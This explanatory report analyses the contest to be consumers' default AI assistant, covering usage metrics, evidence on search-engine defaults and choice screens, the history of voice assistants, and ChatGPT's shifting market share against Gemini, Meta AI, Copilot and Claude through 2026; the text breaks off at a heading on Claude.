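# The Contest to Be Consumers' Default AI Assistant, and the Strategy of Launching Many Products

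## What a default assistant is and how its use is counted

An AI assistant is a general-purpose program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. The default assistant is the one a person gets without choosing. Someone who holds down the side button of an iPhone and asks about the weather gets an answer from Siri, Apple's built-in assistant. Someone who types the same question into the search bar of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, can get one from Meta AI. Meta began opening that bar to questions in April 2024, with an update announced in WhatsApp's *More ways to use Meta AI now available for more people* (2024). Both people could have opened a rival's app in a few seconds, but the firms in this contest are betting that most people will not. Economists call the tendency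 to stay with a preset option, even when changing it is easy, the default effect.

Some default assistants are hard to change. iPhone owners can stop the side button from opening Siri, but they can set it to open another company's voice assistant only if they have a Japanese Apple account and are physically in Japan, according to Apple's developer guide *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*. Elsewhere, users can choose no alternative assistant for a long press, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Lets iPhone Users in Japan Replace Siri With Third-Party Assistants* (2025). Meta's users have even less choice. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns in *Meta AI* that people can mute chats with the assistant but cannot turn it off, and Android Authority reached the same conclusion about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

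An assistant can become the default in four ways. It can come preinstalled, as Google's assistant, Gemini, does on many Android phones. It can open when someone presses a button or says a phrase such as "Hey Siri". It can be built into an app that people already use for another purpose, as Meta AI is in WhatsApp. Or it can be the app that someone opens first out of habit, which requires no control over the device. The person chose that app at first, but after a few months they open it without making the choice again.

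A product can be the default in one of these ways but not in another. Apple offers its newest assistant, Siri AI, as a beta (a test version) that owners of recent devices must turn on in Settings. The button opens Siri either way, so an owner who doesn't turn on the beta keeps getting the older program. A preinstalled app can also go unopened for years.

### The contestants

Five of the main contestants are platform firms, companies that control a channel through which products reach users. The industry calls these channels distribution. Google has Android, the Chrome browser and Google Search. Apple has the iPhone, the Mac and the software that runs them. Meta has WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook. Microsoft, whose assistant is Copilot, has the Office programs and Windows, which runs most of the world's PCs. Amazon has its online shop and the Echo speakers through which people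 talk to its assistant, Alexa.

OpenAI, the leader, is an exception because it owns no widely used operating system, search engine, messaging service or shop. New users have to seek out its assistant, ChatGPT, usually through an app store or browser owned by Apple or Google. Its position depends almost entirely on habit. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, is in the same situation with fewer users.

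### What the position is worth

Subscriptions are the most direct return. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million of them, roughly one in twelve, were paying, according to a Bloomberg report that appeared in Chinese in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The rest can bring in money only in other ways, which largely explains the interest in advertising.

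OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Comscore, an audience-measurement company, looked at hotel-related ChatGPT prompts whose answers included source links, and found ads on 6% of them in March and 24% in May. People asking about hotels are often about to pay for one, so advertisers are buying the chance to reach them as they decide. The rate across all conversations must be far lower.

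A firm can also earn money when its assistant completes a sale, either by charging the seller a commission or, if it owns the shop, by keeping the whole margin. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of research by the app-data company Sensor Tower, reports that shoppers who used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, bought at nearly twice the rate of those who did not. Some of that gap surely reflects selection, because people who ask about a product are more likely to want it already. A shop's owner can also restrict other firms' assistants. AI assistants account for a smaller share of visits to Amazon than to Walmart or Target, which Huang attributes partly to Amazon's limits on outside programs that read its pages.

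Personal data is also useful in two ways. An assistant that can read someone's messages and emails gives more useful answers immediately, and Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* presents this as the new Siri's selling point. The firm may also train later models on what people type, as eSafety cautions that Meta may do.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much all this is worth to a platform firm. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, as saying that the company's approach to AI in Search is to build the experience first, "followed by monetization". Google is paying to hold the position for now, but Alphabet's results for that quarter gave neither revenue for the Gemini app nor the number of paying AI subscribers.

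Two features of users' behaviour affect how long any firm can remain the default. Multi-homing means using two or more competing products in the same period. A person who drafts work emails with ChatGPT and asks Meta AI for a recipe in WhatsApp is multi-homing, and could leave either one with little difficulty. A switching cost is what a user loses in time, data, habit or money by moving to a rival. Someone who has spent a year telling one assistant about a child's allergies and a holiday they are planning would have to explain it all again to another. Stored conversations also make switching harder. Siri's history, for example, syncs by default across all of a person's Apple devices, and the owner can choose to keep it forever.

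### Counting users

The usual measure is active users, the number of people who used a product at least once in a day, a week or a month. The count depends heavily on the period. Suppose 100 people use an app during a 30-day month, of whom 20 open it every day, 30 open it once a week and 50 open it only once. The app has 100 monthly users. In a typical week it has about 62 users, including roughly 12 of the 50 occasional ones. On a typical day it has about 26, so the monthly count is nearly four times the daily one.

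OpenAI publishes weekly users, while Google and Meta publish monthly users, as Samuel Bennett points out in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI's count is therefore stricter. If Gemini's users behaved like the 100 people above, a billion monthly users would mean about 620 million weekly users. The true conversion depends on how often they come back, and Google's October 2026 results included no daily figure to calculate it from.

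Firms have some freedom in how they report usage, and they take advantage of it. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users and that its daily users had tripled in a year. He did not give the number of daily users, so the rise could have been from 50 million to 150 million or from 100 million to 300 million. For Antigravity, a tool for software developers, he reported weekly users instead. OpenAI has also been imprecise. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), from the end of July, does not give the period over which the users were counted. OpenAI later dated its billionth weekly user to August, so the July figure was presumably monthly. Meta has given no total for Meta AI since May 2025.

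Usage figures also depend on which products are counted. 9to5Google (2025) interpreted Google's Gemini figure as covering only the standalone app, on phones and the web, and not Gemini inside other Google products. Pichai separately reported more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Nobody outside Google knows how many people use both the app and AI Mode, so the number who use at least one could be anywhere from just over one billion to nearly two billion.

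Independent estimates don't depend on how companies choose to count their users, but they have their own problems. Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. Bennett, who reports both numbers, notes that Sensor Tower applies one method to every app, which makes its figures better for comparing assistants. Those figures could still be wrong. The gap of 238 million is about the size of Sensor Tower's estimate for Claude's entire audience, and it could come from a generous definition at Google, an undercount at Sensor Tower, or both.

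An undercount is plausible because trackers follow a panel of people and scale up the results. *What’s the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), a post on the long-running Apple blog Daring Fireball, traced part of Sensor Tower's data to screen-time apps that the company owns, such as StayFree. These apps log what people open on their phones, and people who install them to limit their phone use may not use their phones as everyone else does. Comscore records the activity of volunteers, according to its *How AI Is Reshaping the Consumer Journey and Business Decisions* (2026).

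A more serious problem for this contest is that a log of open apps misses assistants inside other apps. When someone questions Meta AI from the WhatsApp search bar, the log records WhatsApp, and when someone uses AI Mode, it records a browser or the Google app. App rankings therefore leave out much of what the platform firms are best at. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, another tracker, reported that the Meta AI app narrowly passed the Gemini app in daily users in the United States in August. Its author, Adam Blacker, added that the ranking covers only mobile apps and that people can also reach Gemini outside its app, but he did not claim that Gemini has more users overall. People can reach Meta AI outside its app too, so the ranking shows little about how many people use either assistant.

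Surveys could fill that gap, because respondents can report using an assistant anywhere, but only if they know what they used. In Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, 38% of American online adults say they have used generative AI, but Forrester thinks most consumers are not necessarily aware when they are using it. Someone who got an AI-generated answer from a search bar may well tell a pollster that they have never used an AI assistant. Surveys therefore tend to favour products that people seek out by name, especially ChatGPT.

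Downloads measure new interest in an app. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, 2026, and that ChatGPT led every day after that until the report's publication in June. Existing users do not download an app twice, so a product with a large, established audience can have fewer downloads than a rival without losing any users. A preinstalled assistant may record hardly any downloads. Downloads also don't show how many people keep using an app. Apptopia put the Meta AI app's churn, the proportion of users who drop an app, at 53%.

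Ranking assistants by time spent produces yet another order. In Huang's figures, the three assistant apps with the most total use in early 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that barely features in American rankings. Per person, Claude's users spent about 120 minutes a month and Gemini's about 100, although Gemini had far more users. Measuring time favors assistants used for long conversations over those used for quick tasks, such as setting a timer with Siri, even when the quick task satisfies the user. Counting prompts, the separate requests a user types or speaks, has a similar weakness. Comscore found 7.1 prompts per conversation on Copilot in March 2026, against 4.9 on ChatGPT and 4.6 on Gemini. Copilot's users may have been absorbed in their work, or they may have had to ask again. A firm's share can also differ widely depending on whether people or prompts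 are counted. For June 2026, Comscore gave ChatGPT about 69% of the category's unique visitors but only 50% of U.S. prompts.

Part of that difference comes from multi-homing, or people using more than one assistant. Each prompt goes to one assistant, so shares of prompts add up to 100%, but a person who visits several assistants is counted in each one's audience. In March 2026, Comscore counted 33.86 million unique visitors to ChatGPT on American desktop computers, 10.66 million to Gemini, 5.02 million to Copilot and 2.66 million to Claude. These add up to 52.2 million, but the combined audience of the major chatbots was only 44.4 million. The sum therefore includes at least 7.8 million repeat counts on desktop computers alone.

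Sensor Tower sells a measure called True Audience, which it advertises as showing real reach "without double counting". *Unlock the Full Power of Web Insights* (Shkut, 2025) defines the measure as "Deduplicated users across desktop web, mobile web, and mobile apps". The advertised claim holds for one product at a time. *Expanding Digital Intelligence* (Shkut, 2025), which introduced the underlying service, describes it as matching web and app users "for a single brand". Someone who uses ChatGPT on a laptop and a phone is therefore counted once, but someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted once for each. Adding the two audiences together counts that person twice.

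This matters most when someone turns audiences into shares. Suppose that in a group of ten people, eight use assistant A and four use assistant B, including two who use both. A reaches 80% of the group, but its share of the summed audiences is eight out of twelve, or 67%. If two more of A's users try B and keep using A, A still reaches 80%, but its share of the sum drops to 57%. Huang reports that ChatGPT's True Audience share has been falling, but doesn't say which total the share is taken from. If that total is the summed audiences, some of the fall may come from people who kept ChatGPT and added a second assistant.

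## What defaults did in search and voice assistants, 2011 to 2022

Web search offers the best evidence of what a default is worth, because Google spent years paying to be the default and researchers have since measured the effect. People who type a question into a phone's browser rarely choose a search engine. The browser uses the one its maker has preset, and the search box on an Android home screen also uses a preset engine. A company that controls one of these entry points, as Apple controls Safari, can sell the default position.

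Google bought almost all of the search defaults. In 2021 it paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers US$26.3 billion, according to a slide shown at its antitrust trial in October 2023 and reported in Laptop Mag's *$26.3 Billion*. Apple received the most. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) cites the US Justice Department's earlier estimate that Apple received $8 billion to $12 billion a year, or 15% to 20% of its worldwide net income. The paper also reports that Google paid about £1.2 billion in the UK in 2019. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through its default contracts.

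### Why rivals could not outbid Google

Google paid its partners a share of the advertising revenue from searches that came through their entry points. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google at the trial, said Apple received 36% of the revenue from Safari searches.

A made-up example shows why this was hard to beat. Suppose that of 1,000 searches typed into a browser, 550 come from people who would use Google whatever the preset engine was, and 450 from people who would stay with the preset engine. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates a similar split for Chrome users. Suppose also that Google earns $50 in advertising per 1,000 searches and a rival earns $35, because fewer advertisers bid for space on the rival's pages.

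With the default, Google collects $50, pays the browser's owner 36% of it ($18) and keeps $32. Without the default, it keeps only the 550 loyal searches, worth $27.50, so it is $4.50 better off paying. The rival would gain 450 searches worth $15.75, so even if it gave all of that to the browser's owner, it would offer less than Google's $18. If the rival earned as much per search as Google, it could offer up to $22.50, but Google could also pay up to $22.50 before it would be better off without the default, so the default goes to whichever company earns more from each search.

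According to Decarolis and colleagues, the UK's competition authority described a similar loop, in which Google's popularity brings it more searches, the searches bring in the money for the next contract, and the contract keeps rivals away from users.

Google's defence was that people prefer its search engine and can switch easily. If that were the whole explanation, its payments for default placement would have been largely wasted.

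### What happened when people tried Bing

Allcott and colleagues tested this in a 2024 field experiment on American desktop users. They recruited people through Prolific, an online survey panel, and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. Of the participants, 96% had been using Google for most of their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to several groups.

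In one group, Google users had to say which search engine they wanted as their default and then follow instructions to set it. Nearly all of them stayed with Google. Only 1.2%, about two of the 149 people, chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's share of the group's searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%.

Other participants were offered money to use Bing for two weeks. Bing's share of searches rose to 31% with a $1 payment, 64% with $10 and 74% with $25. Many people were therefore close to indifferent between the two engines, but about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25.

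After the two weeks, these people chose a default again, this time with no money attached. A third of those who had switched kept Bing. At the end of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches among everyone who had been offered money, including those who had turned it down, compared with 2.5% in the group that had only been asked to choose. In an exit survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Respondents could give both reasons, so the survey cannot fully separate the effect of learning about Bing from the effect of habit.

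The researchers also paid a group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Bing's share fell from 73% during those two days to 50% after a week, and settled at about 40% after four weeks. That was nearly double the 22% in the group paid for two weeks, partly because more people accepted the shorter offer. Among those who accepted, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months, compared with 35% among people who had used it for two weeks and were then asked to choose again. In the exit survey, 42% of those who had stayed with Bing after the two-day offer said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

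#### Separating inattention from preference

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose. In simplified form, the share of users on the engine that is *not* the default is

share = (1 − φ) × S

where φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider the setting, and S is the fraction of everyone else who would pick the other engine, given what they believe about its quality. The full model also includes a cost of switching, but the researchers found it to be negligible. They put φ at 34%.

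The model implies that about 18% of Chrome users who know both engines well would choose Bing. Of every 100 such users, 34 never look at the default setting. If Google is the default, 18% of the other 66 choose Bing, which gives it 12 users. If Bing is the default, it also gets the 34 who never look, for a total of 46, even though users' preferences are the same. Bing's actual share among Chrome users is only 1.3%, rather than 12%, mainly because most of them have never tried it and think it is worse than it is.

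The researchers estimate that Bing's share of the whole US desktop market, including people whose browser presets Bing, would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone knew both engines and chose attentively. Google would still have 76%, so most of its lead reflects real preference. The default accounts for the rest, largely by keeping people from finding out that they might like another engine.

Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would keep using Bing. In another simulation, Bing was the default for two weeks and users then had to choose a search engine. Google's share fell by 15 points and users were no worse off.

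Small differences in quality seem to have mattered little. For some of the people paid $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page. They rated Bing lower than other participants did, but its share fell by only 3.4 points. That is within the margin of error, though the true fall could have been as large as 9 points. Giving Bing all of Google's data on searches and clicks would raise the proportion of searches that lead to a click only from 23.5% to 24.8%, according to a more speculative estimate from Bing's own logs.

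People who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engine for $10, so the payment results probably overstate how many people in general would switch. The sample was also younger and better educated than the American public. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google on litigation. The experiment covered only computers, and changing a setting may be harder on a phone. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) set out a 15-group experiment to fill that gap. On iPhones, they use Apple's Shortcuts tool to change people's default search engine automatically.

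### What choice screens changed

In 2010 the European Union made Microsoft show Windows users a choice screen, a list of competing browsers from which they had to pick one. Until then, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had been their default. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared Internet Explorer's share in Europe with its share in other rich countries and found that the screen had lowered its European share by about 2 percentage points within a year.

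Google introduced a choice screen for search engines on new Android devices in Europe in March 2020. Buyers saw Google and three rivals that had won an auction by offering Google the most money for each user who picked them. After complaints from smaller engines, Google made entry free in September 2021 and lengthened the list to as many as 12. The published version of *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that the screen changed Google's share of mobile search by less than 1 percentage point. One reason is that people who kept their old phones never saw it. The 2023 version estimated that showing the screen on every Android device would have cut Google's share by only about 3 points.

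Google lost more than 10 points in Russia and in Turkey, but neither case shows that choice screens work well. Russia's regulator required a choice screen on both new Android phones and those already in use, but it also banned Google's exclusive deals with phone makers. The main alternative on the screen was Yandex, a strong local search engine. Turkey had no choice screen. Its regulator let phone makers sell the default to other companies, and Huawei, a major brand there, switched to Yandex. The Turkish result looks much like the experiment with Bing, where changing the default moved many more people than asking them to choose.

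The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on large technology platforms, extended choice screens to Apple's devices in March 2024. Vasquez Duque estimates that it lowered Google's share of search by less than 1% and Chrome's share of browser use by less than 2.5%. The effect was proportionally much larger for Firefox, a small rival. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, found that, from 15 months after the change, daily use of Firefox in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads, and 12% higher on Android, than it would otherwise have been.

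These findings are compatible because a browser with 1% of the market that grows by 113% still has only 2.1%, so the market leader loses little share. The gap between iPhones and Android probably arose because Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mainly to people setting up a new device. Apple's later version also put the newly chosen browser in Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen, which may have helped as much as the choice itself. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data. The data did not show which browsers Firefox's new users had left.

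### Voice assistants had the default and little use for it

The voice assistants of the 2010s started with the kind of default position that Google was paying for in search. Apple introduced Siri on the iPhone in 2011. Microsoft released Cortana in 2014 and built it into Windows 10 the following year. Amazon launched Alexa in its Echo speaker in 2014, and Google released Google Assistant in 2016 and put it on Android phones.

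Voice assistants reached hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft said in 2017 that Cortana had more than 140 million monthly users. Apple said in January 2018 that people were actively using Siri on more than half a billion devices, and Amazon said a year later that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. Google claimed 500 million monthly users for its assistant in January 2020. Like the monthly counts that firms publish today, these figures are weak evidence of how much people relied on the assistants.

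Business Insider reported in November 2022 that Alexa was receiving a billion requests a week by its fourth year, but that most were simple commands to play music or give the weather. Amazon earned almost nothing from these requests. It sold Echo speakers at around cost and hoped to make money from what people did with them, especially shopping. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not done so again. Amazon disputed this.

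Business Insider reported that the Amazon division that included Alexa lost more than $3 billion in the first quarter of 2022, mostly on Alexa and other devices, and that the hardware team was on course to lose about $10 billion that year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, but that figure includes products such as Kindle e-readers, so Alexa's own losses were smaller. Apple and Google did not publish separate results for their assistants. Microsoft closed Cortana's phone apps in March 2021 and stopped pinning it to the taskbar in Windows 11 later that year.

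Voice assistants differed from search partly because they had to give people a reason to speak to them, whereas someone typing into a browser already has a question and the default only determines which search engine answers it. The assistants of this period matched requests to actions that programmers had set up in advance, so they handled timers well but often failed at anything unusual. After a few failures, people kept to the commands that worked. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, blames a "blank page meets boil the ocean" problem, in which a product offers to do everything and leaves the user to think of something to ask.

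By 2022 people in the industry and in government had concluded from this record that a default is powerful when the products are alike, or when users think any difference isn't worth their attention. "Even where users can change the default, they rarely do," the Justice Department wrote in its case against Google. It had used similar evidence against Microsoft in the 1990s, when Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that made it the default and from 20% to 30% at the others, according to Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*. Providers that expected their customers to like Internet Explorer may have been more willing to make it the default, so the default may not account for the whole gap.

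The second lesson was that a default does not make people use a weak product. Vasquez Duque notes that Internet Explorer was losing share worldwide while it still came with Windows. Its reputation was so poor that people joked about using it only to download a better browser. Amazon reached a similar conclusion about Alexa in November 2022, when it cut jobs in its devices division after eight years of putting the assistant in people's homes.

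## ChatGPT's lead and the pursuit by Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the same month that Amazon cut jobs in the division behind Alexa. OpenAI called the product a research preview, meaning a public test. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company wanted to see what would happen if people could use an advanced model directly. ChatGPT was at first only a website, which people had to hear about and look up. OpenAI released an iPhone app in May 2023 and an Android app in July.

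People came to ChatGPT with something to ask. Friar mentions students stuck on homework, parents planning trips and budgets, and patients preparing for a doctor's visit. Unlike Alexa's owners, ChatGPT's users didn't have to work out which commands it understood, because a language model will attempt almost any request.

*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users in 2023, faster than any earlier product. Moore and Moore both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Growth sped up in March 2025, when people used ChatGPT's new image generator to fill social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. At the peak, ChatGPT was adding a million users an hour. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* reports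 500 million weekly users at the end of March, 700 million in August and 800 million in October.

Growth then slowed for a while. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It had more than 900 million in late February 2026, passed a billion in August and now cites about 1.2 billion, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

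### The platform firms respond

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, moved first, putting one of OpenAI's models into its search engine as Bing Chat in February 2023. Bing was so small next to Google that Microsoft had little to lose. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thought at the time the bet was well worth making. In mid-2025, he concluded in *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* that Bing had gained little if any ground from it.

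Microsoft's stronger channel was the PC. It added an assistant called Copilot to the Windows 11 taskbar in September 2023, renamed Bing Chat to Copilot two months later, and announced a Copilot key for new keyboards in January 2024.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. It renamed the product Gemini in February 2024 and released an Android app that could replace the older Google Assistant. It then added Gemini to Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace office programs, and in 2025 to the Chrome browser. Google had more to lose than Microsoft because, as Thompson points out, chatbots threaten the search business that pays for everything else. It also added AI to search, first with AI Overviews, summaries above the ordinary results, and in May 2025 with AI Mode. Moore and Moore cite an estimate from Yipit, a consumer-data company, that only about 2% of Google's weekly search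 users were trying AI Mode late that year.

Meta had the widest reach in messaging. It introduced Meta AI in September 2023, brought it to WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and added it to those apps' search bars the following April. In April 2025 it released a separate Meta AI app, which drew bad publicity that June because some older users had unknowingly posted their conversations to its public feed.

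In May 2025 Meta said Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) questions that figure because no one outside Meta knows how many of those people meant to use the assistant rather than tapping it once by accident. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta AI's separate app had only 26.6 million monthly users that December.

In mid-2025 Thompson wrote that ChatGPT had won the consumer market and was more likely to extend its lead than to lose it.

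### Gemini's surge and OpenAI's "code red"

Late in August 2025 Google released an image generator and editor called Nano Banana. According to the Google executive Josh Woodward, cited by Moore and Moore, people made 200 million images with it in the first week, and Gemini gained 10 million new users. In November Google released Gemini 3, a model that raised Gemini's share of weekly app downloads. Between August and November, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by The Information, visits to Gemini's website doubled while visits to ChatGPT's rose about 1%, and Gemini's monthly users grew about 30% to 346 million while ChatGPT's grew about 5% to 810 million.

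At the start of December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red", an internal order to focus on ChatGPT and delay other projects. The Wall Street Journal reported that the delayed work included advertising, agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a personalized daily briefing. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11 and a new image generator a few days later. Models take months to train, so the order could have done little more than speed up the final weeks of work on GPT-5.2. OpenAI was nevertheless testing ads in ChatGPT within about two months.

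ChatGPT's usage did not recover quickly after the code red. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's compilation of Similarweb's web-traffic estimates, puts ChatGPT at 64.5% of visits to the seven largest assistant websites in January 2026 and 53.7% in May. Its share then rose for four months. The consultancy Graphite, which also used Similarweb data but included phone apps, found that ChatGPT's use was largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and began rising again in July, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The code red probably had a small effect, since the recovery came more than six months later and Momentic attributes the gain in web share to shrinking rivals.

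### How far ChatGPT's share has fallen

The most widely quoted market shares come from Sensor Tower, which estimates each assistant's monthly audience across phones and the web. ChatGPT's worldwide share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* puts Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3% in May 2026.

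ChatGPT kept growing, from 810 million monthly users in November 2025 to 1.1 billion in May 2026, a gain of about 290 million. Over the same period, Gemini gained about 316 million, going from 346 million to 662 million. ChatGPT's share fell because the rest of the market was growing faster.

Sensor Tower's three shares also imply a total of 2.37 to 2.39 billion users. ChatGPT has 1.1 billion (46.4%), Gemini has 662 million (27.7%), and Claude has 245 million (10.3%), according to a user figure from International Business Times. These three audiences alone add up to about 2 billion, so the total is probably the sum of every assistant's audience, which double-counts people who use more than one.

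The same survey answers can make ChatGPT look nearly universal or well short of a majority, depending on the total used. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked US adults which chatbots they ever use. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 6% for Claude and 3% for Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters. About half of adults use any chatbot, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT therefore reaches almost nine in ten chatbot users, but the seven percentages add up to 116, and its 44 is only 38% of that.

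Apptopia uses a narrower measure, the number of people in the United States who open each assistant's phone app on a given day. ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT's share then dropped below 40% in March. Apptopia put Claude's share at 1.3% in December 2025, 16.6% in July and 14.4% in August.

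Gemini's share in August was 17.2%, just behind Meta AI's 17.7%. Part of Gemini's drop since January is due to Apptopia leaving Meta AI out of its totals until July. Without Meta AI, Gemini would have had about 21% in August, still below its January share.

The newest figures are for web visits. The table uses Momentic's numbers to show each assistant's share of worldwide visits to the seven sites. Meta AI is missing because it is mostly built into Meta's other apps.

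| | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5 | 79.0 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Monthly visits to ChatGPT's site fell from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion in October 2026, while the seven sites together gained about 2.25 billion. Gemini gained about 1.46 billion and Claude about 1.05 billion, together more than the whole increase. ChatGPT did better in the United States, where its visits rose 14% and it still has 62.9% of the total, against 16.5% for Gemini and 14.8% for Claude.

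ChatGPT's lead is much larger when phone apps are included. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of website visits and app sessions across six assistants in September 2026, or 61 billion of 76 billion, and that no rival reached 10%. ChatGPT's website had about 5.9 billion visits that month, so roughly nine in ten of its sessions came from phones. An app session can be as short as a single question, and a person may open the app several times a day, so this measure gives more weight to assistants that people open often, which is relevant in a contest over habit.

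### Did distribution cause the shift?

The popular explanation for ChatGPT's loss of share is that Google and the other platform firms used their distribution to catch up. EMARKETER, a market-research company, argues that OpenAI can't match the reach its rivals get from their own search engines, office software, operating systems and shops. Huang attributes Gemini's growth to its place in Android and Google's other services. Google's reach is enormous, and Gemini has added more monthly users than any of ChatGPT's other rivals.

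The timing fits less well. Gemini came to Android in February 2024, but it had only 14.7% of US daily app users in January 2025. Its share was about 13% late that summer and then nearly doubled to 25% within six months, according to Apptopia data in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Google released Nano Banana and Gemini 3 during those months. Android seems to have given Gemini a base of about one in seven US daily users, and Gemini didn't grow beyond it until Google released something new. Its share later fell, even though Google's distribution had not shrunk.

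The releases may not account for all of the rise, because Google was also distributing Gemini more widely at the time. It added Gemini to Chrome for American users in September 2025. A popular new feature also spreads faster when the app is already on people's phones.

Momentic's country figures don't suggest that people with Android phones generally end up using Gemini. Most phones in India and Brazil run Android, yet in September 2026 Gemini had only 20% of assistant web visits in India and 26% in Brazil, compared with 36% in Japan, where iPhones are unusually common. This is weak evidence, because web visits leave out the Android app.

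#### Copilot

Copilot is the usual example of distribution failing to win users. Its phone app's daily users in the United States fell 84%, from 1.1 million in March 2026 to 181,000 in July, according to Apptopia. In August Microsoft merged the app into the one it sells to businesses.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Microsoft preinstalls Copilot on PCs, but it doesn't control phones, where Copilot has to compete in Apple's and Google's app stores. The collapse shows that Copilot did badly without a default. Much of Copilot's use happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office programs, and neither Apptopia's app counts nor Similarweb's visit counts include it. That probably explains how 17% of American adults could tell Pew that they use Copilot.

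American visits to Copilot's website rose from 21.5 million in February 2026 to between 40 and 48 million a month from March to June. In those months, 66% to 69% of visits ended after a single page. Momentic thinks people were coming from another Microsoft product, since people who had chosen Copilot would have stayed longer. In October, after the surge, the average Copilot visit lasted two and a half minutes, compared with six and a half for ChatGPT.

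#### Meta AI

Meta's experience with its separate app supports the same conclusion. The app ranked 57th in the US App Store when Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and it rose to 5th within a day. Meta already owned its social networks, so the new model and the publicity around it must account for the jump. The gains lasted beyond the first week, and the app's share of US daily users reached 18% in July. But its users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in it, compared with 22 minutes for ChatGPT's users, according to Apptopia.

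#### Claude

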